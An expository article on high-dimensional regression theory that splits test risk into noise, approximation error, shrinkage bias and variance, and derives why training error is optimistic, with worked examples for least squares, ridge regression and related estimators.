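# Approximation error, variance and noise in high-dimensional regression, and why training error lacks the variance term

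## Squared-error regression, training error and test risk

Regression predicts a number, such as a house price or a patient's blood pressure, from a list of measurements. An analyst fits a formula to examples with known answers, then applies it to new cases. The analyst wants a small error on the new cases but, when fitting the formula, can measure only the error on the examples, which is usually lower. An exact theory describes the gap between the two errors when they are measured by squares and the formula is linear in its parameters.

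Legendre published least squares, the standard method of fitting, in 1805 as a way to fit curves to planetary data, and Gauss, who published his version in 1809, claimed to have used it since 1795 (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026, *Mathematics of Data Science*). Historically, data sets often had many examples and few measured quantities. The older theory gives poor guidance when a medical study records thousands of gene-expression levels for far fewer patients.

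### The data and the model

Each example consists of an input x and a label y, and the usual assumption is that

y = f*(x) + ε,

where f* is an unknown but fixed function and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The value f*(x) is the average label among all cases with input x, and no other function of x has a lower expected squared error. Even someone who knew f* exactly would miss by ε each time, so σ² is a floor under the error of any predictor. The n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and new examples come from the same distribution.

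The theory also assumes that the noise is independent of the input. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, call this assumption "less innocuous" than the others, since it excludes data whose labels are noisier for some inputs than for others. Incomes, for instance, probably vary more among people with more education than among those with less.

The model predicts y by a weighted sum of p features, xᵀβ = x₁β₁ + … + x_pβ_p, where x now stands for the list of features and β for the list of p parameters. The prediction only has to be linear in β, so the features can be complicated nonlinear functions of the raw measurements. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, write that a neural network behaves like a linear regression with one feature per weight if training barely moves its weights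 from their random starting values. The network's output is then approximately linear in the change of the weights. They add that this does not hold for networks that learn their features during training, as many do.

The model is well specified if the true function f* has the form xᵀβ, and misspecified otherwise. In either case, some parameter vector β* has the lowest expected error on new data within the class. This vector depends on the population, not on the sample. Its expected error beyond the noise is the approximation error, one of the three parts of the error on new data.

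### Training error and test risk

Write X for the n × p matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and y for the list of n training labels. A fitting procedure turns X and y into an estimate β̂. The training error is the mean squared error on the same examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂)²,

and the test risk is the expected squared error on a new example (x₀, y₀), independent of the training set:

E[(y₀ − x₀ᵀβ̂)²].

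The training error can be computed from a single sample. It varies from sample to sample, and its expectation averages over X and y. The test risk averages over X and y too, because β̂ depends on them, and also over x₀ and y₀. Each training label affects the training error in two ways, as the target and through β̂, whereas y₀ does not affect β̂. Subtracting σ² from the test risk leaves the excess risk, the part that a better model or more data could remove.

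Much of classical statistics worked with a quantity between training error and test risk, which is the error on fresh labels drawn for the same n training inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani call this the Same-X error, or Fixed-X if the inputs are not random. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, traces many textbook intuitions about overfitting to this choice. According to Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, the same-input error is generally a good stand-in for the test risk when the function is smooth and n is large compared with p, but the two can be far apart in high dimensions.

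The original papers differ in what they mean by "risk". Hastie and colleagues, for example, hold X fixed and compare the prediction with the noiseless signal, so their formulas leave out the σ² that noise adds to the error on a new label.

### Three estimators

Ordinary least squares chooses β̂ to minimise the training error. Setting the gradient to zero gives the normal equations, XᵀXβ̂ = Xᵀy. If the p columns of X are linearly independent, which requires p ≤ n, then XᵀX has an inverse and the solution is unique:

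β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The fitted values Xβ̂ are the orthogonal projection of y onto the p-dimensional space that the columns of X span. The training error is the squared length of the residual y − Xβ̂, divided by n.

With p > n the inverse does not exist, and infinitely many parameter vectors solve the normal equations. The usual choice among them is the shortest, the minimum-norm solution

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy,

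where the superscript ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is nonzero and gives zero in the rest. When the columns of X are independent the formula reduces to ordinary least squares, so it covers both cases. When X has rank n, as it generically does for p > n, the fit reproduces every training label exactly. This is interpolation, and the training error is then zero. The choice of the shortest solution may look arbitrary, but gradient descent makes it unprompted. Started from β = 0 with a small enough step, each update adds a combination of the training inputs, so the parameters never leave the space those inputs span, and the minimum-norm solution is the only solution in that space.

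Ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of the parameters. It minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

and its solution is

β̂_λ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The added term raises every eigenvalue of XᵀX by nλ, so the inverse exists for every λ > 0, whatever the sizes of n and p. As λ shrinks to zero the ridge solution tends to the minimum-norm solution, hence the name "ridgeless" regression for the latter. (Some textbooks omit the factor 1/n in front of the loss, and their penalty then corresponds to nλ.)

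If the only training example has features (1, 1) and label 2, the parameters (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit it exactly, and (1, 1) is the minimum-norm solution. Ridge regression with λ = 1 instead gives (2/3, 2/3), which predicts 4/3 and leaves a training error of 4/9.

### Covariance and its eigenvalues

The error of any of these estimators on new data depends on how the features vary together. For features with mean zero, the covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along its direction. For example, two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 have eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. The inputs vary most along the direction in which both features rise together and least along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. The trace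 of a matrix, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. In this example, Tr Σ is 2, the total variance.

A direction of small variance has two opposite effects. The training data contain little information about the parameter along it, so the estimate there is poor. But new inputs hardly vary along it either, so a poor estimate does little damage. For least squares in a well-specified model one can work out the balance. Substituting y = Xβ* + ε into the formula for β̂ gives

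β̂ − β* = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε,

and for given X this error has covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Averaging the squared prediction error over a new input then gives

(σ²/n) Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ), with Σ̂ = XᵀX/n.

This is the estimation variance, the part of the test risk that comes from random variation in the training sample. Σ̂ is the sample covariance of the training inputs, which estimates Σ. If Σ̂ equaled Σ, the product inside the trace would be the identity matrix, the trace would be p, and the variance would be σ²p/n. Each direction would then contribute σ²/n, regardless of its eigenvalue.

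### The proportional limit

If p stays fixed while n grows, Σ̂ converges to Σ. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, call this the regime of classical statistics. The estimation variance is then close to σ²p/n and goes to zero, so it is easy to treat as a small correction. The training error and the test risk of least squares approach the same value.

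In many current problems p is at least as large as n, and a better guide is the proportional limit, in which n and p grow together while p/n tends to a fixed ratio γ. In this limit Σ̂ does not converge to Σ. For a matrix X of independent standard Gaussian entries, Bandeira and colleagues give the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value as roughly (√n + √p)/(√n − √p). With four examples per parameter that ratio is 3, so the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂ is 3² = 9 times the smallest, even though all the eigenvalues of Σ are equal. Because the least-squares formula inverts Σ̂, the eigenvalues that are too small increase the error more than the ones that are too large reduce it.

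Rosset and Tibshirani calculated the variance exactly for Gaussian inputs. It is σ²p/n at the training inputs. New inputs add (σ²p/n)(p + 1)/(n − p − 1), for a total of σ²p/(n − p − 1), for any invertible Σ and any p < n − 1. In the proportional limit with γ < 1, the total becomes σ²γ/(1 − γ), which Hastie and colleagues state for a wider class of input distributions. The table lists values of the exact formula with σ² = 1.

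| Training examples n | Variance, p = 10 | Variance, p = n/2 | Variance, p = 9n/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.112 | 1.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 1.002 | 9.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.0002 | 9.01 |

The variance nearly disappears as the data grow if the number of parameters stays fixed at ten. But if there is one parameter for every two examples, the variance stays as large as the label noise, and a hundredfold increase in data barely changes it.

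In simulations with n = 100 and p = 50, Rosset and Tibshirani found that these formulas predicted the extra variance very accurately for normal and uniform inputs but clearly underestimated it for heavy-tailed ones. The realised risk for a single training sample can also differ from its predicted limit. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) examines these differences and traces the worst outcomes of ridgeless regression to small positive eigenvalues of the sample covariance. A fixed ridge penalty λ > 0 keeps the corresponding terms bounded.

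### Overparameterised models

Hastie and colleagues call a regression problem overparameterised when p/n exceeds 1. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the model be complex enough to interpolate the training data and that training actually achieve this. It is simplest to call a problem overparameterised whenever p > n and treat interpolation as a separate property, because ridge regression with p > n and λ > 0 has more parameters than examples but does not fit the labels exactly. The stricter definition matters when people apply results to large language models. Developers often pretrain these in one pass or a few passes over the data, without bringing the training loss near zero, so Dar and colleagues do not count such pretraining as a standard case of their theory.

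An overparameterised model does not necessarily predict badly. Its test risk can fall again as p increases beyond n, a pattern known as double descent, while its training error stays at zero.

### Fixed and fitted predictors

If a predictor is fixed before seeing any data, its squared error has the same expectation on a training example as on a new one, since both come from the same distribution, and its training error converges to the test risk by the law of large numbers. This reasoning fails when the predictor is chosen using the same data. As the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out, each term of the training error then depends on the full data set, so the terms are no longer independent, and their average is typically too low. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) gives a short proof of the direction of the gap for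 any procedure that minimises training error over a fixed class of models. If we fit the same class to a second sample of n examples, the second fit's error on that sample is no larger than the first fit's, because the second fit minimises the error there. The two fits have the same expected training error, so the first fit's expected error on fresh data is at least as large as its expected training error. Efron named this gap the optimism of the training error in 1986. The proof does not determine the size of the optimism, which can range from zero, for a predictor fixed in advance, to the whole test risk, for one that interpolates.

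## Splitting test risk into approximation error, variance and noise

To work out the optimism of a fitted model, we need the components of its test risk. For squared loss and a model that is linear in its parameters, we can find them in two steps, each of which expands a square and shows that the cross terms average to zero.

### Noise, approximation error and distance from β*

The best-in-class parameter β* leaves part of the true function unexplained. Call this part η(x) = f*(x) − xᵀβ*. The error of a fitted model on a new example is then a sum of three pieces:

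y₀ − x₀ᵀβ̂ = ε₀ + η(x₀) + x₀ᵀ(β* − β̂).

Hold the training sample fixed for now, so that β̂ is just a list of numbers, and average the square over new examples. The cross terms that contain ε₀ vanish because the noise has mean zero at every input and is independent of the training sample. That leaves one cross term,

2 E[η(x₀)x₀]ᵀ(β* − β̂),

which vanishes because of the definition of β*. At the minimum of E[(y − xᵀβ)²] the gradient is zero, so E[x(y − xᵀβ*)] = 0. The noise contributes nothing to this expectation, and therefore E[xη(x)] = 0. The expected squared error on a new example is then

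σ² + A + (β̂ − β*)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β*), with A = E[η(x)²].

Here Σ is E[xxᵀ], which is the covariance matrix when the features have mean zero. *Random Design Analysis of Ridge Regression* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2011) starts from this identity. The identity holds for any parameter vector, including least squares and ridge estimates.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, stress that these cancellations follow from the definitions, without assumptions about the data. They also point out that the noise cancellation is stronger, because the noise is orthogonal to every function of the features, whereas η is orthogonal only to their linear combinations. For instance, if x is standard normal and f*(x) = x², the best straight line is the constant 1. The remainder, x² − 1, is uncorrelated with x but completely determined by it. So η cancels only if the fitted predictor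 is linear in the same features as the best linear predictor.

### Averaging over training samples

The last term still depends on the training sample. Let β̄ = E[β̂] be the average of the fitted parameters over training samples, and write β̂ − β* as (β̂ − β̄) + (β̄ − β*). The cross term is 2(β̄ − β*)ᵀΣE[β̂ − β̄], which is zero because β̂ − β̄ averages to zero. The test risk is therefore

σ² + A + B + V,

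where

B = (β̄ − β*)ᵀΣ(β̄ − β*) and V = E[(β̂ − β̄)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β̄)].

B is the squared shrinkage bias and V is the estimation variance. Textbooks usually report A + B as a single squared bias. Dar and colleagues separate the two, calling A the misspecification bias and B the in-class bias.

The second step assumes that β̄ exists, which is not always true. Dar and colleagues show that when the features are Gaussian and do not exactly determine the labels, the average of the minimum-norm fit is undefined at p = n, and the variance is infinite at p = n − 1 and p = n + 1.

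We can compute all the terms by hand in a small example. Let x be 1 or 2 with equal probability, let y = x² without noise, and fit y = βx by least squares to n = 2 examples. The best parameter is β* = E[xy]/E[x²] = 4.5/2.5 = 1.8.

| Training inputs | Probability | β̂ | Expected squared error on a new example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |

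The test risk is 0.825. The approximation error, which is the error of β*, is 0.4. The average fit is β̄ = 1.65, so B = 2.5 × 0.15² ≈ 0.056. The rest is V ≈ 0.369.

The split into A and B is valid only as an average over inputs. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the usual formula at a single input x₀ as the sum of the noise variance there, the squared bias and the variance. But the squared bias at a single input need not equal the sum of an approximation part and a shrinkage part. In the example, the average prediction at x = 1 is 1.65 and the truth is 1, so the squared bias is 0.42. The best predictor's squared error there is 0.64, which alone exceeds the squared bias. At x = 2 the discrepancy has the same size and the opposite sign.

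### When three terms are enough

Many accounts list only approximation error, variance and noise. For least squares with p < n this is often justified. Substituting y = Xβ* + η + ε, where η now lists the unexplained parts at the training inputs, gives

β̂ = β* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(η + ε).

The noise term averages to zero for any X. If η is independent of the features and has mean zero, the η term also averages to zero, and B = 0.

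Without that independence, B is generally not zero. In *Correcting the bias in least squares regression with volume-rescaled sampling*, Dereziński, Warmuth and Hsu (2018) state that least squares on a random sample is typically biased for β* when nothing is assumed about the noise, which they define as the whole residual, including η. For given training inputs, least squares averaged over label noise gives the best fit to the true function at those inputs, but this fit changes with the inputs and its average need not equal β*. They correct the bias by adding p examples drawn jointly from an input distribution reweighted by the squared volume that the points span. With one feature, this means drawing the extra example with probability proportional to x². In the small example, training on one ordinary example and one such extra example gives an average fit of exactly 1.8.

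When p is fixed, the bias of ordinary least squares is rarely worth correcting if the goal is prediction. The gap β̄ − β* shrinks like 1/n, so B shrinks like 1/n², while V shrinks only like 1/n. With 100 training examples in the same problem, B is about 0.00001 and V is about 0.0026.

A ridge penalty makes the fourth term necessary. In a well-specified model, the ridge estimate for given inputs has mean (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ̂β*, which differs from β* whenever λ > 0 and β* ≠ 0. If Σ̂ equalled Σ, ridge regression would multiply the component of β* along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s by s/(s + λ). For the two correlated features of the previous section, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, a penalty of 0.1 would keep 95% of the first component and half of the second. Hsu and colleagues show that errors in the estimated covariance have only a second-order effect once n is large enough. In the proportional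 limit these errors remain, and the ridge formulas for that regime need an effective ridge κ larger than λ.

When p > n, the fourth term appears even without a penalty. The minimum-norm solution lies in the space spanned by the n training inputs, so it misses the part of β* outside that space. If the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the training inputs span a uniformly random n-dimensional subspace, and projecting β* onto it multiplies β* by n/p on average. When p = 2n, the average fit is therefore half of β*, and B is a quarter of the signal variance ‖β*‖².

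### Approximation and estimation, bias and variance

Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced another two-part split to learning theory in the 1970s. Its approximation error is the A defined above, the excess risk of the best predictor in the class. Its estimation error is the additional risk of the predictor that minimises the training error. Many authors describe this split as equivalent to the bias-variance decomposition. Brown and Ali (2024) collected several such statements in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* and showed that they are wrong.

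Approximation error is a property of a function class, while bias is a property of a training procedure, because computing it requires averaging the procedure's predictions over training samples. Brown and Ali prove that the bias equals the approximation error plus an "estimation bias", which is the risk of the average predictor minus the risk of the best one in the class. Estimation error therefore contributes to both bias and variance. For linear models, the estimation bias is B.

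Brown and Ali add that the two splits agree for ordinary least squares because it is unbiased for β*. This requires the condition on η given above. The two splits differ in the small example, which uses ordinary least squares. The approximation and estimation errors are 0.4 and 0.425, while the bias and variance are 0.456 and 0.369.

For classes that are not linear, the split into approximation and estimation error can disagree completely with the split into bias and variance. Suppose the label is 0 or 2 with equal probability whatever the input, so that f* = 1 and σ² = 1, and the class contains only the constants 0 and 2. Minimising the training error on a single example selects the constant that equals the label. Both constants have excess risk 1, so the approximation error is 1 and the estimation error is 0. But the fitted constants average to 1, which equals f*, so the bias is 0 and the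 variance is 1.

This can happen because the average of predictors in the class may lie outside it. Brown and Ali illustrate this with regression stumps, which are step functions with a single step. The average of two stumps with different thresholds has two steps, and it can fit better than any single stump. In their experiment with regression trees on synthetic data, the bias fell to zero beyond depth 6 while the approximation error stayed positive. A bias of zero therefore does not prove that the class contains the true function. Linear models avoid this problem because an average of linear predictors is also linear and cannot fit better than the best one, so B is never negative.

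If the procedure does not minimise the training error, Brown and Ali add an optimisation error, the risk of the actual fit minus the risk of the minimiser, and count it in the variance. It can be negative, as when a ridge penalty improves on least squares. Work on neural networks often uses similar names for different quantities. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure optimisation error on the training data and define statistical error as the largest gap between training error and risk over the class. The excess risk is then at most the approximation error plus twice the expected statistical error plus the expected optimisation error. This upper bound holds for general losses, but it is not a split of the risk and can be very loose. For linear regression with unrestricted parameters, the largest gap is infinite whenever Σ̂ differs from Σ, so the bound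 is useful only after one restricts the size of the parameters.

### Unmodelled signal as extra noise

Suppose that the true function is linear in a long list of features and that the model uses only p of them. If the omitted features are independent of the p included ones and have mean zero, their contribution to the label is a random quantity with mean zero and variance A, independent of everything the model can see. A fitting procedure cannot distinguish it from label noise. Dar and colleagues use this observation to separate the effects of misspecification on bias and on variance. The formulas for a well-specified model then apply with σ² + A in place of σ². For least squares with Gaussian features and p < n − 1, the test risk becomes

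(σ² + A)(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) = (σ² + A)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1).

The omitted signal raises test risk both because the model cannot predict it and because the model fits it by mistake. Suppose there are 100 independent features with variance 1 and coefficient 0.1 each, label noise of variance 0.5, and 100 training examples. A model with 50 of the features has A = 0.5 and a test risk of about 2.02. About 1.02 of that is estimation variance, half of which comes from the omitted features. A model with no features, which always predicts zero, has a test risk of only 1.5.

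Some nonlinear functions behave in the same way when there are many features. Rocks and Mehta (2022), in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, let the label depend on a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of many Gaussian inputs. Their model does not use these inputs directly but p random linear combinations of them. In the proportional limit, the variance of the nonlinear part simply adds to σ² in the formulas for training and test error. If p is smaller than both n and the number of inputs, their terms combine into a test risk of

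(σ² + A)/(1 − p/n),

where A contains both the nonlinear part of the signal and the linear part that the p combinations fail to capture. This is the limit of the formula for omitted features.

The equivalence between the nonlinearity and independent noise fails in small problems where η depends on the features. In the example with y = x², independent noise of variance 0.4 would add 0.256 to the test risk through the fit, whereas the nonlinearity, whose mean square is also 0.4, adds 0.425.

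Adding the right features to the model lowers A but does not change σ². Whether an omitted measurement contributes to A or σ² depends partly on how the input is defined. If nobody recorded the measurement, it is not part of the input, and its effect on the label is noise.

### What is held fixed

Bias and variance also depend on which random quantities one averages over. In the example with y = x², there is no noise, but the fit still varies from sample to sample because the inputs do. Buja and colleagues call this a "conspiracy" of nonlinearity and random inputs. Its effects can be visible in real data. They regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six measures of demographics and building use, then computed bootstrap standard errors by resampling whole examples. These ranged from 0.61 to 1.80 times the textbook values. The textbook formula assumes both a linear true function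 and constant noise variance, so we cannot tell from this comparison alone how much of the gap is due to nonlinearity.

Rosset and Tibshirani first average over the noise with the training inputs fixed, then average over the inputs. Under this convention, the small example has no variance because nothing varies once the inputs are fixed.

| Split of the same test risk, 0.825 | Systematic part | Part due to the sample |
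|---|---|---|
| Approximation and estimation error | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Bias and variance over whole training samples | 0.456 | 0.369 |
| Bias and variance for given training inputs | 0.825 | 0 |

They separate the bias at the training inputs, 0.2 in this example, from the "excess bias" at new inputs, here 0.625. The excess bias was also the larger of the two in their simulations with a nonlinear true function, 100 examples and 50 features. They prove that for least squares neither the excess bias nor the excess variance can be negative. With a heavy ridge penalty the excess variance is negative, so the error can be lower at new inputs than at the training inputs, the reverse of the usual order.

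For p > n, the split between bias and variance depends on whether X is held fixed, even if the model is well specified. With independent features of variance 1 and no label noise, the minimum-norm solution has expected error (1 − n/p)‖β*‖², the average squared length of the part of β* outside the span of the training inputs. Hastie and colleagues, who hold X fixed, count all of this as bias. If one averages over X as well, the bias is (1 − n/p)²‖β*‖², and the remaining (n/p)(1 − n/p)‖β*‖² is variance. When p = 2n, this moves half of the error from bias to variance.

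In a model with random features, one must also choose whether to hold the random layer fixed or average over it. Rocks and Mehta average only over the training data when they define bias and variance, and find that the variance diverges at the interpolation threshold while the bias stays finite. They report that earlier studies of the same model disagreed about whether the bias diverges because those studies used different definitions. The test risk is the same under every definition. Splitting the variance by source can make such studies easier to compare.

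### Other losses

The approximation/estimation split works for every loss because it only adds and subtracts the risk of the best predictor in the class. The bias-variance split relies on expanding a square whose cross terms vanish in expectation, so it does not hold for every loss.

Under zero-one loss, which counts wrong classifications, variation between training samples can raise or lower the error. Suppose that the correct class at some input is certain, and that 60% of training samples lead to the correct prediction. The majority prediction is then correct, and the variation raises the error from 0 to 0.4. If only 40% of samples lead to the correct prediction, the majority prediction is wrong, and the same amount of variation lowers the error from 1 to 0.6. A measure of variance that does not depend on the label cannot account for both changes.

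Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, derives an additive split for the Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and the log-likelihood losses of many standard statistical models. A Bregman divergence measures how far a strictly convex function lies above its tangent at the prediction. Baygin and colleagues express the common view that the split is specific to squared loss, which is nearly right but leaves out the rest of this family.

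Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, considered continuous, non-negative losses that are zero only when prediction and label agree. He proved that, if the variance must not depend on the labels, the only such losses with an additive split are Bregman divergences and losses that become Bregman divergences after an invertible change of variables. Squared error is the only symmetric loss among them, again up to a change of variables, so absolute error has no such split.

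Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, does have such a decomposition, but its "average" prediction is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two equally likely training samples lead to predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for the correct class, this average is 0.75, rather than the arithmetic mean of 0.7. The expected loss is 0.399, of which 0.288 is the loss of the average prediction and 0.112 is variance.

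## Why the variance term is missing from training error

The test risk is the sum of label noise σ², approximation error A, shrinkage bias B and estimation variance V. For least squares, the training error is usually lower than σ² + A + B, because the error in estimating β* enters it with a minus sign.

### The least-squares identity

Let r = y − Xβ̂ be the list of residuals. The normal equations, XᵀXβ̂ = Xᵀy, are equivalent to Xᵀr = 0. The residuals are therefore orthogonal to every column of X, and hence to every combination of columns, including X(β̂ − β*). Now write the errors that β* makes on the training examples as

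y − Xβ* = r + X(β̂ − β*).

The two vectors on the right are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the left side. Dividing by n and rearranging gives

(1/n)‖y − Xβ̂‖² = (1/n)‖y − Xβ*‖² − (1/n)‖X(β̂ − β*)‖².

The left side is the training error of the fit. The training error of β* has expectation σ² + A, because β* does not depend on the sample. The remaining term, (β̂ − β*)ᵀΣ̂(β̂ − β*), is the estimation error of β̂ measured at the training inputs, and it is subtracted. The test risk, which is the expected error on new examples, is σ² + A plus (β̂ − β*)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β*). Estimation error therefore lowers the training error and raises the test risk.

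The identity holds for every sample, whatever the noise and the true function. It also holds for the minimum-norm solution with p > n, which satisfies the same normal equations. If that solution interpolates, the two terms on the right cancel.

The previous section's example, in which x is 1 or 2, y = x² and n = 2, illustrates the identity. In this example, β* is 1.8 and there is no label noise.

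| Training inputs | Probability | Training error of β* | Estimation error at training inputs | Training error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The approximation error is 0.4, but the estimation error lowers the average training error to 0.2. It also adds 0.425 to the average test risk. These amounts differ because the squared error in β is weighted by Σ̂ on the training data and by Σ on new data. When both training inputs are 1, for instance, Σ̂ is 1 and Σ is 2.5, so the same error in β lowers the training error by 0.64 and raises the test risk by 1.6.

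Ridge regression changes the normal equations to (1/n)Xᵀr = λβ̂. The residuals are no longer orthogonal to the columns of X, so a cross term survives:

(1/n)‖y − Xβ̂‖² = (1/n)‖y − Xβ*‖² − (1/n)‖X(β̂ − β*)‖² − 2λβ̂ᵀ(β̂ − β*).

If the penalty has shrunk β̂ well short of β*, the product β̂ᵀ(β̂ − β*) is negative and the extra term raises the training error. For example, if the only training example has features (1, 1) and label 2, β* = (1, 1) and λ = 1, then the ridge estimate is (2/3, 2/3). The training error of β* is zero, the estimation error subtracts 4/9 and the extra term adds 8/9, so the training error of the ridge fit is 4/9. The estimation error of a ridge fit includes the effect of shrinkage, and the extra term can be larger than the estimation error that is subtracted.

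### Noise in the fitted values

The identity compares β̂ with β*. A second calculation separates the noise from the signal. It applies to any method whose fitted values are ŷ = Sy, where the n × n matrix S depends only on the inputs. For least squares, S = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, and for ridge regression, S = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Hold the inputs fixed, and let f be the list of true values f*(xᵢ), so that y = f + ε. The residuals are

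y − ŷ = (I − S)f + (I − S)ε.

Now draw fresh labels ỹ = f + ε̃ at the same inputs, with new noise ε̃, and keep the old fit. The errors are

ỹ − ŷ = (I − S)f − Sε + ε̃.

Averaging the squares over the noise gives

training error: (1/n)‖(I − S)f‖² + σ²(1 − 2 tr S/n + tr SᵀS/n),

error on fresh labels: (1/n)‖(I − S)f‖² + σ²(1 + tr SᵀS/n).

The training error and the error on fresh labels have the same systematic part, which contains approximation error and shrinkage bias at these inputs. Both also include the variance of the fitted values, σ² tr SᵀS/n, so the variance is not actually missing from the training error. But the training error also contains −2σ² tr S/n, which comes from the covariance between the noise and the fit. Each training label pulls its own fitted value towards itself, which shrinks the residual. The error on fresh labels has no such term because those labels did not influence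 the fit.

For least squares, S is a projection onto a p-dimensional space, so tr S and tr SᵀS both equal p. The variance adds σ²p/n to the training error, and the covariance subtracts 2σ²p/n. Bach (2020) calculates in *Learning theory from first principles* that this leaves a training error of σ²(1 − p/n) in a well-specified model, compared with σ²(1 + p/n) on fresh labels.

Geometrically, the noise in the n labels has components along n orthogonal directions, each with expected square σ². Least squares fits the p components that lie in the column space of X, so the residuals contain only the other n − p. The errors on fresh labels contain n components of new noise and the p components of old noise that least squares fitted.

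If the noise is Gaussian, its components in the absorbed directions are independent of its components in the others. For given inputs, the training error of a well-specified model is then independent of the estimation error, so two samples with the same training error can have very different estimation errors. The training error can still help to estimate σ², and through σ² the average size of the estimation error. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, use it this way when p < n, dividing the mean squared residual by 1 − p/n.

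We can also work out the balance for each example separately. In least squares, the i-th diagonal entry of S, hᵢ, is called the leverage of example i. In a well-specified model, the example's squared residual averages σ²(1 − hᵢ), and the squared error on a fresh label at the same input averages σ²(1 + hᵢ). If we fit y = βx to nine examples with x = 1 and one with x = 10, the last example has leverage 100/109, or about 0.92. Its expected squared residual is the smallest of the ten, at about 0.08σ², but its expected squared error on a fresh label is the largest, at about 1.92σ².

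For ridge regression, S has an eigenvalue a = s/(s + λ) for each nonzero eigenvalue s of Σ̂. Each a contributes a² to tr SᵀS and 2a to the covariance term. Since a is less than 1, the covariance term is more than twice the variance term. The penalty also reduces the variance faster than the covariance. When a = 0.5, the variance is a quarter of its least-squares value, while the covariance is half of its least-squares value.

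Authors use "degrees of freedom" for different traces. Bach uses it for tr SᵀS, whereas *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) uses it for tr S, which determines the optimism. The two traces are equal for least squares but not for ridge regression. Neither alone gives the noise missing from ridge residuals, which is proportional to 2 tr S − tr SᵀS. Timmermans and Alvarez approximate the missing noise by raising the shrinkage factor a in each direction to a fixed power and summing the results. They found experimentally that a power of 1/4 gave good noise estimates at moderate noise levels. For mild shrinkage, this is close to the exact count. At a = 0.8, for example, it gives 0.95 and the exact value is 0.96.

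The formulas also cover methods without parameters. A k-nearest-neighbour fit predicts the average label of the k closest training examples. At a training input, one of these is the example itself, so every diagonal entry of S is 1/k, and both traces equal n/k. The noise contributes σ²(1 − 1/k) to the training error and σ²(1 + 1/k) to the error on fresh labels, as if least squares had fitted n/k parameters. If we instead average the k nearest *other* examples, the diagonal of S is zero, the covariance term disappears, and the noise contributes σ²(1 + 1/k) to both errors. The training error then includes the full variance because no label influences its own prediction. Leave-one-out cross-validation relies on the same idea.

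### Optimism as a covariance

On fresh labels at the same inputs, the optimism of a linear fit is 2σ² tr S/n. There is a more general formula that does not need linearity. Let ŷᵢ be the fitted value at example i from any procedure whatever. The fresh label ỹᵢ has the same distribution as yᵢ but is independent of ŷᵢ. Expanding both squares, the terms E[yᵢ²] and E[ŷᵢ²] cancel, leaving

E[(ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] − E[(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = 2(E[yᵢŷᵢ] − E[yᵢ]E[ŷᵢ]) = 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

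Averaging over the examples gives

optimism = (2/n) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

Statisticians call this Efron's optimism theorem. Mallows and Stein published earlier forms of the idea, which Efron generalised in *The Estimation of Prediction Error* (2004). The theorem does not require Gaussian noise, a correct model or a fit obtained by minimising some criterion. One displayed formula in Rosset and Tibshirani omits the factor 2, but their least-squares results include it.

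The degrees of freedom of any procedure can be defined as the sum of covariances divided by σ². Patil and colleagues interpret this quantity as the number of features with which least squares would have the same optimism. If the noise is Gaussian and the fit varies smoothly with the labels, then by Stein's formula each covariance equals σ² times the expected derivative of ŷᵢ with respect to yᵢ. The optimism then measures how much a small change in a label moves its own fitted value.

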